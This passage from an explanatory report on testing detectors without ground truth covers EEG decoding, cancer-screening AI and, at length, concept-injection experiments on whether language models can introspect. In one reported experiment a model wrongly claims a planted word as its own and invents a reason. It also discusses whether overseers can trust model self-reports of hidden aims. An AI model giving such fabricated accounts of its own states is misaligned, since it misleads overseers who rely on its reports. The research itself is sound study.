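| Wrong, but of the same kind | 38% | 24% |

The remaining errors are the most worrying in practice, because a hospital is more likely to mistakenly attach another patient's X-ray than a photograph of a street sign. Some may not be errors, since a different image can happen to show what the question asks about. The training also raised the share of valid images that the model wrongly declined from 3% to 15%, and the share after training ranged from 3.5% to 25% between runs.

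Another experiment shows how a model could pass a removal test that uses only black images without learning to check its evidence. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version only on correct and black images. It never produced a mirage for a black image, but did so for 92% of wrong images of the same kind.

### Noise in place of brain recordings

Other researchers have claimed to turn brain activity into text using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a well-known system that converts recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles into input for BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, to write out the sentence.

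The researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers during training, testing or both. A system trained on real recordings might fail on noise merely because the noise is unfamiliar, so a system trained and tested on noise provides a fairer baseline for performance without a signal. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of the system's words that also appear in the correct sentence.

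| Trained on | Tested on | Correct preceding words supplied | System on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The recordings made no useful difference. The scores in the third column are nearly three times as high because the test gave the system most of the answer. A language model writes one word at a time, and each choice depends on the words before it. In teacher-forcing, the evaluator replaces the model's previous words with the correct ones before the model chooses the next. Someone who has just read "neither is" can often guess "it" without any brain recording, and a wrong guess doesn't affect later words because the evaluator corrects it first. Teacher-forcing is a normal way to train a language model, but it can't be used to decode what a patient who cannot speak is trying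 to say, because nobody can supply the correct sentence.

Without this help, the system's output had little to do with what people had read. For a review that called a film neither good nor monstrous, it produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Such a sentence can still score a few points because it shares common words with the correct one. Without help, another language model, T5, scored about one point higher with EEG than with noise, which might reflect real signal or chance.

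In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise test with eight models on the same collections of recordings and again found no statistically detectable difference between EEG and noise. They argue that the recordings partly explain this result, because a person's EEG changes from day to day and nobody in these collections read the same sentence in several sessions. They therefore recorded people silently recalling the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They measured how well each model's summary of the EEG correlated with a numerical summary of the sentence's meaning, rather than having the models produce text. BART's correlation was 15% with EEG and 6% with noise, and the other models also did better with EEG.

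This may be a faint signal, but for all eight models, the noise scores on the new recordings match those on the old ones to two decimal places, although the sentences and participants differ. The researchers may have reused the old baseline. If so, the gap could partly reflect the change of material. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but the participants repeated sentences, so the models may only have had to recognise familiar sentences instead of decoding new ones. A stronger test would run the noise baseline on the new recordings and keep every test sentence out of training.

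## Tests that plant a known signal

Removing a signal shows whether a detector depends on it. Evaluators can also add a known signal and check whether the detector reports it. This gives them ground truth they would otherwise lack, because they know which trials contain the added signal.

Airports use this method to test X-ray screeners. Almost no passengers carry a bomb, and if a screener misses a knife, nobody may ever find out. Many machines therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine reveals that the threat was fictional and records a hit; otherwise it records a miss. After a few hundred insertions, a supervisor can estimate the screener's sensitivity during ordinary work.

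The estimate applies to the images in the machine's library, which screeners may learn to recognise. An inserted image may also have edges or shading that a real gun would not. The insertions also make threats much more common. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so the same screener might do worse on a machine that inserted no images.

When a language model says that it notices something about its own internal state, no one can check the claim as directly as a screener can check a suspicious bag by opening it. Planting a known state in the model is one of the few ways to test such a claim.

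### Injecting a concept

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its activations form a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the model changes the list in turn. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, so adding the right list of numbers, or vector, makes a model more likely to talk about bread, for example. Lindsey used this to plant concepts:

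1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and take the average.
3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. The remainder is the bread vector, without whatever all such requests have in common.
4. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
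5. On injection trials, add the vector to the activations at the chosen layer while the model reads the question and answers. On control trials, add nothing.

new activations = old activations + strength × vector

The text is identical in both kinds of trial, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the vector.

Claude Opus 4.1, now superseded, was one of the two best models in the study. It succeeded about 20% of the time, and only with the best layer and strength. To count as a success, it had to say that it noticed a thought and name the right concept. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones made the answer about the injected concept. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

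A model injected with a bread vector soon starts writing about bread, and could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept. In one trial that failed this test, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that this was odd. In the successful trials, the model had not yet written anything that could have revealed the injection, so the information must have reached the answer through its activations.

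The model might also have said yes as a way to start talking about bread. To test this, Lindsey invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could bring up the concept whichever answer it gave. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. But it did much worse when it hadn't been told about injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, and its answers suggested that it had noticed the concept in only two of the 50 injection trials.

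Another experiment resembles the one in which researchers gave dog handlers false beliefs. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's claim that it meant to say the word therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine report would, but the claim was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

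### Detecting a change without identifying it

Outsiders cannot inject vectors into Claude models, so other researchers have used models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest such models, one Qwen and one Llama. Detection depended heavily on which layer received the vector.

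| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Said it detected a thought | 4% to 54% | 4% to 32% |
| Named the right concept | 1% to 14% | 1% to 13% |
| False positives in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

By the 3/*n* rule, the true false-positive rates in the last row could be as high as about 10% and 6%, so detection may be no better than chance at the weakest layers, though it is clearly better than chance at the best ones. The percentages exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often produce, so the detection rates across all injections are lower than those in the table.

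Of Qwen's answers that gave a specific wrong concept, 75% were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying the injected concept, and then guess.

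Qwen seems to name the right concept largely because the injected vector keeps influencing what it writes. Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in the middle or later layers. In the other, they injected throughout, and wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while right ones came as late as 43 words in.

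Correctly naming a planted concept can be weak evidence that a model can tell whether one is present. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes an experiment in which the evaluator wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and the model supplied only the concept. One model's top choice was the planted word in 93 of 99 cases, but it never had to decide whether a thought had been planted.

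Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have better evidence that some information about the content survives. They injected one of nine concepts during the first part of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials, so a bias toward the word "death" could not by itself produce the right number. With the best of 24 prompts, the output read from a late layer favoured "programming" almost every time it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have left lasting effects which the model used without recognising them as unusual, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree that their test cannot rule this out.

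### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reports a different result with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The study measured the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Without an injection, the gap was −3.96 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about a 2% chance of yes. The most effective injection raised the gap by 3.19. If any rise above the usual level counts as a detection, the model was right 97% of the time. But the same injection raised the gap by 3.22 when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The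 two rises were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the model's answers contained no sign that it had detected anything.

This shows a weakness in using obvious questions as controls, though it doesn't refute Lindsey, who counted actual answers from a far more capable model. A rise of 3.19 turns a 2% chance of yes into about 32%. If the answer is so obvious that the gap starts at −10, the same rise leaves the chance of yes at about 0.1%. A question about injected thoughts could therefore get many more yes answers while a question about breathing underwater got none, even though the gap rose equally for both.

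Control questions are more informative when the model is less certain of the answers. Pearson-Vogel's team found that injections barely affected answers to obvious questions, but raised the chance of yes by up to 26 percentage points on factual questions that the model often got wrong, compared with up to 39 points on the question about injections. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether someone had injected a thought into another model, and at many layers it answered yes as often as when asked about itself. Even with settings that favoured genuine detection, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were still lower than for the question about itself, so a general push towards yes probably explains part of the effect in Qwen, but not all of it.

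Asking a model which sentence contains the injection avoids the problem, because a tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, and the same small Llama model that had failed the yes-or-no test picked the right one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected into later layers.

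However, locating an injection may be fairly easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using a model's activations just before it answered. On an untrained model, the classifier was right 37% of the time, against 11% by guessing. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98%, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of training, the model answered correctly 90% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network by itself, and a model could learn to report that trace without any wider ability to inspect its own processing.

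### Prompts that imitate an injection

In each trial of the main experiment, Lindsey either altered the model's activations or did nothing unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have done just as well as one that recognised an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial, which left the activations alone but began the prompt with about twenty sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

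Four of their five open models often reported an injection in these trials. The table gives the rate of such reports for three of the five models when the only other answer was that there had been no injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when there was only a strange prompt. This mistake is partly understandable, because the prompt was pushing the model towards a concept and none of the available answers let it say so. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40% of the injection trials as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. It classified 17% of the prompt-only trials as injections and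 28% as prompt manipulation. When it reported anything, it chose "injection" in 52% of the injection trials and 38% of the prompt-only trials. The difference is small, and the results varied widely between concepts.

Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access: the model's report must depend on something in its internal state that nobody could infer from the input. In some earlier experiments, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Singh's team found that a simple classifier given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models' success was not evidence that they had introspected. Injection experiments meet this condition because the text is the same on every trial.

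The second condition, second-order computation, requires the model to represent something about its own representations, such as the fact that someone has altered them, and to base its report on that. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed some threshold might be very accurate, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense. Singh and colleagues concede that even a model that passed their three-way test might work like this program. To find out, researchers would need to study how the model produces its reports, for example by creating cases where the number is high without an injection, or low with one.

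An overseer who only wants an alarm against tampering doesn't need the second condition, since the threshold program would be enough. Confusing injections with odd prompts is a more practical problem. Users send odd prompts all the time, and injections are rare outside laboratories, so most alarms from a model like Gemma would be false.

### Evidence from inside the models

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They identified patterns of activity, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering no by default. An injection activates many other patterns in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to their normal level, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept, once it was told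 that there was one, fell only from 58% to 46%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detecting a change and identifying it are largely separate.

The same team has evidence against the idea that injected vectors simply push the model towards answering yes. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, adding a vector might make the model say yes, but adding its opposite should not. The researchers subtracted the vector for one easily detected concept from the vector for another, then injected the difference and its opposite in separate trials. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

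The ability also appears to depend on training. Before Gemma was trained to be an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in 42% of control trials, about as often as when a thought had been planted. After that training, it had no false positives. When the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false positives from 0% to 7%. They take this as a sign that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect.

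Pearson-Vogel's team found something similar in the Qwen model that denied injections by default. When asked about a past injection, it had a 0.3% chance of saying yes. Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised this to 39.9%, while the chance of a false positive rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. In the layers near the end of the network, the tendency to say yes was close to 100% after an injection, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. However, the same document made a larger Llama model much less accurate. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained it, so it seems to have detected a change without identifying what kind it was.

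In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models on a stricter task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and took the model's answer from its scores before it wrote anything. The model therefore could not infer the answer from its own output, and the researchers did not need another model to judge the answers. The three models located the injection 44% to 66% of the time on average. A few components helped to choose the position, and when the researchers redirected these, the reported position usually changed too. However, when the researchers numbered the positions in a random order, Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection in 87% of trials without one.

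The papers disagree about these findings less than their titles suggest. Macar's team describes the mechanism as anomaly detection, and Singh's team says that anomaly detection can explain the reports. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change, whereas Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the change as a fact about itself. If a model says "I detect an injected thought about bread", the experiments give some support to the claim that something has changed but much less to the claim that it was an injection, and "bread" may be a guess.

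### From planted signals to natural ones

All of these experiments test whether a model can report a signal that researchers planted. Overseers mostly want to know about states that arise on their own, such as doubt about an answer or an undisclosed aim, and success with planted concepts need not carry over to these states. The planted signals are often very strong. In the main test by Rubin and colleagues, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. A model's ordinary states may be much fainter, and they fit the context, so a mechanism that detects anomalies might miss them.

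Dog trainers have a similar problem with substitute materials. Real explosives are dangerous and hard to obtain, so some trainers use imitations that give off part of the same odour, or tiny amounts of explosive mixed into something harmless. A dog that always finds the substitute has shown only that it can smell the substitute. If the imitation lacks part of the real odour, the dog may miss a real bomb, and if it contains something extra, the dog may learn to detect that instead, as some dogs did with the plasticiser from pipettes. Even when the planted material is genuine, dogs can do much better on planted targets than on natural ones. The bed-bug team in New Jersey found most of the hidden sachets of live bugs but few natural infestations.

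Success at reporting one planted state may not carry over to another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes attempts to get models to report an injected state of pain. The injection changed how a model behaved, and the researchers could still detect it in the activations where the model formed its answer. They could also train a model to name the state without error. Without that training, the models rarely reported it more often than in matched control trials, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

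A dog trainer can test a dog on a real explosive, but researchers have a harder time finding a natural state of a language model to use as a test. If they produce the state with a prompt, such as a sad story, the model can infer from the story what it is supposed to report. Injecting the state directly into the model's activations, rather than through text, avoids this problem but also makes the state unnatural.

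Researchers can plant a known signal by training a model. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and others, who trained two OpenAI models to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to rent. The researchers had picked at random how much each person cared about features like size and price, and never stated these weights in the training text. The models' descriptions of the weights correlated moderately with the weights that guided their choices (0.54 and 0.50). *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that this kind of self-description can lag far behind the behaviour it describes and then appear quite suddenly, so testing too early in training could miss it.

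Plunkett's team then trained the models on examples of accurate reports about planted weights. Afterwards the models also gave better descriptions of preferences that nobody had planted, with the correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is evidence that an ability learned on planted signals can carry over to natural ones, but it is limited because the models may have been recalling facts about themselves rather than observing how they decided. The researchers could also check the natural preferences only because preferences show up in choices, which they could count. A state that left no trace in a model's behaviour would need a different check.

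## Later diagnoses as ground truth

Evaluators reliably know the right answer when they plant a signal themselves, but for a natural signal, such as an early tumour, they usually depend on a reference standard, which may miss cases that a better detector finds.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and that the standard test finds 80 of them with no false positives. A perfect detector flags all 100, but evaluators who check its alerts against the standard test count 20 of them as false, so its positive predictive value appears to be 80%. A worse detector that flags only the 80 diagnosed people would appear to have a value of 100%, and one that flags those 80 plus 20 healthy people would also appear to have a value of 80%.

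| Detector | Alerts | Apparent predictive value | True predictive value | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the standard test | 80 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the standard test and flags 20 healthy people at random | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Follow-up can distinguish the perfect detector from the one that adds random alerts. If 15 of the 20 disputed people fall ill within three years, the perfect detector's score rises to 95%, while the other detector's score hardly changes. The remaining five may fall ill later or never, so even the corrected score can be too low.

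### CT scans from before a pancreatic cancer diagnosis

Pancreatic cancer suits this method because it rarely goes undiagnosed for long, and some patients had an abdominal CT scan months or years before their diagnosis. Researchers collect scans that radiologists judged normal at the time, mix them with scans from people who stayed free of the disease, and check which ones the software flags. Nobody had run the software when the scans were taken, so its alerts can't have affected who was later diagnosed.

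A scan that a radiologist judged normal may still show visible signs of cancer. *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer Who Underwent Imaging*, a British study, examined patients whose scans had not led to a diagnosis. It found that in 26% of cases, radiologists had missed a visible lesion, and in another 20%, they had reported an abnormality that nobody investigated. In the remaining 54%, nothing on the scan had raised concern. Only software that detects cancers in this last group could be perceiving something that radiologists can't.

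Two systems published in 2026 have had fairly large tests. The Mayo Clinic's REDMOD analyses the texture of the pancreas. It targets cancers in which experts can discern no mass even when they look again, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. *Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography* (Li, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, ePAI, which outlines suspected tumours.

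| | REDMOD | ePAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time from scan to diagnosis | 3 to about 36 months | 3 to 36 months |
| Median lead time of detected cancers | 475 days | 347 days |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 47% (75 of 159) |
| Specificity | 81% | 88% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity in a comparison | 39% | 5%, against 31% for ePAI on the same 13 scans |

The lead times depend heavily on when patients happened to be scanned. MDedge reports that an earlier Mayo model, from 2023, also detected cancers a median of 475 days before diagnosis, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%. These lead times don't show how early the software could have detected a cancer if patients had been scanned every month.

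### How the radiologists compared

BMJ Group, which publishes the journal where the REDMOD study appeared, emphasised in its press release that the software was nearly twice as sensitive as radiologists. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the software's sensitivity was 68% and the radiologists' was 23%. But REDMOD also flagged 19% of the people who did not develop cancer, and GI & Hepatology News notes that the radiologists had higher specificity in some comparisons. The radiologists might have found more of the cancers if they had flagged scans as readily as the software did. The study also used only two radiologists, with three years' experience after residency, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

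Li's team compared ePAI with 30 readers, half of them still in training. The readers knew that some scans came from people with cancer, but not how many. On average, they reported cancer on 5.4% of the 13 scans taken before diagnosis and 4.6% of the normal scans, so they did little better than chance. ePAI detected four of the 13 and gave false alerts on about 7% of the normal scans. The comparison is rough, because four in 13 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 61%.

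The readers then looked at the same scans with ePAI's output beside them. Their sensitivity rose to only 12.3%, or 1.6 of the 13 cancers, although the software had marked four. On average, they must have rejected more than half of its correct alerts. That is understandable, since they could see little or nothing at the marked spots, but a detector can therefore correctly detect a signal its overseers can't see and still make little difference.

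### Whether the software detects a tumour

The choice of controls affects how far these results can be trusted. REDMOD's 1,243 controls had not developed pancreatic cancer up to three years later, and the researchers matched them to the patients by age, sex and scan date. The age match was loose, with an average age of 69 for patients and 64 for controls. The pancreas changes with age, so this difference may have helped the software a little. The researchers also tested REDMOD on two outside collections, where its specificity was 81% and 87.5%, but these contained only people without cancer, so they could not be used to test its sensitivity.

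ePAI learned what a normal pancreas looks like from people who were donating a kidney, who are unusually healthy. Almost all of their scans dated from before 2010, while the other scans ran up to 2020, so the age of the scanner could have become a spurious cue of the kind found in other medical images. Among kidney donors in the test set, 1.3% got a false alert. Among controls from other hospitals, 12% did. Most of those controls came from Central Europe, whereas the 159 patients scanned before diagnosis came from California and East Asia, so the 47% and the 88% describe rather different populations.

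A later diagnosis proves that the patient eventually had cancer, but not that a tumour existed at the time of the scan. Software could do well by recognising a high-risk pancreas rather than a tumour. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report using features of the main pancreatic duct to predict the disease up to 10 years in advance, and "detection" is probably the wrong word for a prediction that early. The REDMOD researchers describe what their software finds as "stage 0" cancer, but the later diagnosis can't confirm that stage because nobody examined the tissue under a microscope at the time.

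Location is a better test, because a general sign of risk would not reveal where the tumour would appear. ePAI marked the correct third of the pancreas (head, body or tail) in 75% of the cancers it detected. But in the REDMOD study, 64% of the cancers were in the head, so software that always marked the head might have been right almost as often.

### Using the software on new patients

Follow-up could show only a few of REDMOD's false alerts to be correct, because it flagged 19% of the controls and pancreatic cancer is far too rare for that many to have had it. The cancer's rarity would also reduce the share of alerts that are correct in practice. About 15% of the people in the REDMOD study went on to have cancer, and at that rate some 40% of alerts would be correct. Li and colleagues put the rate at around 4% in high-risk groups, where 14% of alerts would be correct, and at no more than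 0.03% in the general population, where about one alert in 860 would be correct.

There are no published prospective results for either system, in which researchers run the software on new patients and follow their outcomes. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* describes a study that is enrolling people with new diabetes and a high risk score. Clinical Trials Finder lists it as a feasibility study of 100 people that began in March 2026. If 4% of them have pancreatic cancer, the study will include about four cases, too few to measure sensitivity.

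PANDA, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, is further along. It reads CT scans made without contrast dye, on which tumours are especially hard to see. The Decoder reports that a hospital in Ningbo ran it on more than 180,000 scans from November 2024. It gave 1,400 alerts, about 300 of which needed follow-up, and around two dozen cancers were found. That is about one cancer for every 58 alerts, or one for every 12 patients followed up.

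*AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026), an article in a Hangzhou newspaper, gives newer totals of more than 240,000 scans and 84 cancers, 43 of them early. An additional 60,000 scans are unlikely to have found 60 more cancers, so the two reports probably counted cancers differently. Neither report gives the number of cancers that PANDA missed. The hospital could estimate this by checking which unflagged patients later developed the disease.

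夏 also cites a trial in Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group were alive after a year, compared with 49% in the control group. If the year began at diagnosis, the comparison unfairly favors the screened group. For example, software might find a cancer in January of this year that would otherwise have been diagnosed 16 months later, in May of next year. If treatment fails and the patient dies in November of next year, just as they would have without the software, they have survived 22 months after diagnosis instead of six. REDMOD's median lead time was 475 days, so more than half of the patients it detected would survive for a year after an earlier diagnosis even if treatment did nothing. Counting deaths from the day people entered the trial avoids this problem.

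*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a recent review, found no evidence that using AI software on scans leads to earlier-stage diagnoses, more operations or longer survival. *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* (2024) describes a trial that could help provide that evidence. It randomly assigns radiologists to work with or without PANDA's results.

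### Extra tests for people who are flagged

Once doctors act on alerts, the alerts affect who gets a diagnosis. Suppose software flags 1,000 of 10,000 people at random, and 2% of both the flagged and unflagged groups have a disease that is causing no symptoms. Doctors test everyone who was flagged and find 20 cases. They test one in ten of the others, for unrelated reasons, and find 18 of the 180 cases. The recorded rate of disease is then 2% among flagged people and 0.2% among the rest, so a worthless alert appears to identify people at ten times the risk of everyone else. This is the same verification bias as in the police logs, and waiting longer corrects it only if the missed cases eventually cause symptoms.

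The EAGLE trial avoided the problem by hiding some of the alerts. Yao and colleagues (2021) report the trial in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and doctors can't reliably tell from it how strongly the heart is pumping. The software estimates whether the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat, is 50% or less. Doctors can check the estimate with an ultrasound scan within days.

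The researchers randomised 120 primary-care teams, with 358 clinicians, to receive the software's results or to work as usual. They randomised whole teams because a doctor who saw results for some patients might start to treat the others differently. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and were having an electrocardiogram anyway. The software flagged about 6% of them.

| | Clinicians not shown results | Clinicians shown results |
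|---|---|---|
| All patients: had an ultrasound | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| All patients: new diagnosis within 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Flagged patients: had an ultrasound | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis within 90 days | 14.5% | 19.5% |

Showing clinicians the results led to about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Clinicians who saw the results ordered only slightly more ultrasounds overall, and at the usual rate of diagnoses per scan, those would have added about one diagnosis per 1,000 patients. Most of the increase seems to have come from clinicians using the alerts to choose patients who were more likely to need a scan.

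The group whose results stayed hidden provides the cleaner test of the software because its alerts could not affect who got an ultrasound. If every diagnosis came from an ultrasound, about 38% of the flagged patients who were scanned had a weak heart, compared with roughly 5% of the unflagged patients who were scanned. Doctors had chosen all these patients for a scan, so the rates may be lower among people who weren't scanned. Even when clinicians saw the alerts, half of the flagged patients weren't scanned. The true share of flagged patients with a weak heart could therefore be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the unscanned patients had one, to 39% or more, if they were like the scanned patients. The trial measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether patients lived longer or felt better.

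### Breast cancers found between screening rounds

Breast screening has a built-in way to find misses, because some women who get a normal result are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the Swedish MASAI trial, which used these interval cancers as its main outcome. The trial counted cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

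The trial randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so the trial tested the software and its readers together, as certification tests a dog and its handler.

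| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Several news reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%. The difference is 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The reported 27% drop in more aggressive interval cancers is based on even fewer cases. The trial aimed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did so while reducing the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

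The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031, as epocrates reports), but it is harder to interpret than it looks. The calculation treats the interval cancers as the misses:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%, and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Any cancer found at screening counts as a hit, including one that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). If the AI group had found its 76 extra cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared without any reduction in interval cancers.

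The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Many of the other extra cancers were probably slower tumours that would have been found at the next round, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have been noticed. To find out, researchers would need to keep following both groups while giving them the same screening. If the AI only found cancers sooner, the control group should catch up over the next few rounds. Any gap that remains after many years is an estimate of overdiagnosis. Counting deaths would show whether earlier detection helped, which is the more important question, but it would take longer and need more women.

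Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses. Some will have begun after the mammogram, and some tumours that the radiologists missed will still be undetected two years later. Because the women were randomly assigned to the two groups, these errors should be about equal in both, so the comparison remains fair even though neither sensitivity estimate is exact.

Overdiagnosis is less of a problem in the pancreatic studies, since every cancer in them was eventually found without the software. That advantage disappears once hospitals use the software on new patients. The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* describes a patient in Ningbo whose tumour was a rarer, less aggressive type than the usual pancreatic cancer. Surgeons can't hold off treatment to see what such a tumour would have done, so no individual case can show whether the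 alert saved a life.

### Detectors that change before the results arrive

A new version of a detector can come out before the outcomes for the old one are known. MASAI recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and published its final results in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the trial's software as Transpara 1.7.0, and a clinic that buys Transpara now may get a later version. PANDA's developers have also built an upgraded version, PANDA Pro.

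Stored scans solve part of this problem. Researchers can run the new version on old scans and compare its alerts with known diagnoses, provided that its developers did not train it on the same patients. Veeva's *Research of the Application of Pancreatic Cancer Screening Artificial Intelligence Model* describes a comparison of PANDA and PANDA Pro on consecutive past scans. A rerun can show whether the new version flags more of the people who later fell ill, but not whether radiologists would have believed the new alerts. Li's readers rejected more than half of the correct alerts they saw. If an update changes how often the software raises an alert or how it displays one, only another trial with radiologists can measure the effect.

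## Theory of what can be certified without ground truth

Some signals never lead to a diagnosis or any other outcome that would show whether a detector was right. If nobody can plant the signal either, the evaluator has only the detectors' answers. A few theoretical results show how much the evaluator can prove from them.

### Judges with limited perception

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes perception as sorting inputs into classes. An agent can tell apart inputs in different classes but not inputs in the same class. Mahran uses this to work out what a judge can learn by testing another agent.

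Suppose there are four boxes, two blue and two yellow, and one box of each colour contains TNT. A human judge can see the colours but can't smell the TNT, so the judge can distinguish only two classes, blue and yellow. The judge presents each box in turn and asks the detector to pick a match from a duplicate set of four. The judge counts a pick as correct if it seems identical to the box presented.

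| What the detector perceives | Number of classes | Result after all four boxes |
|---|---|---|
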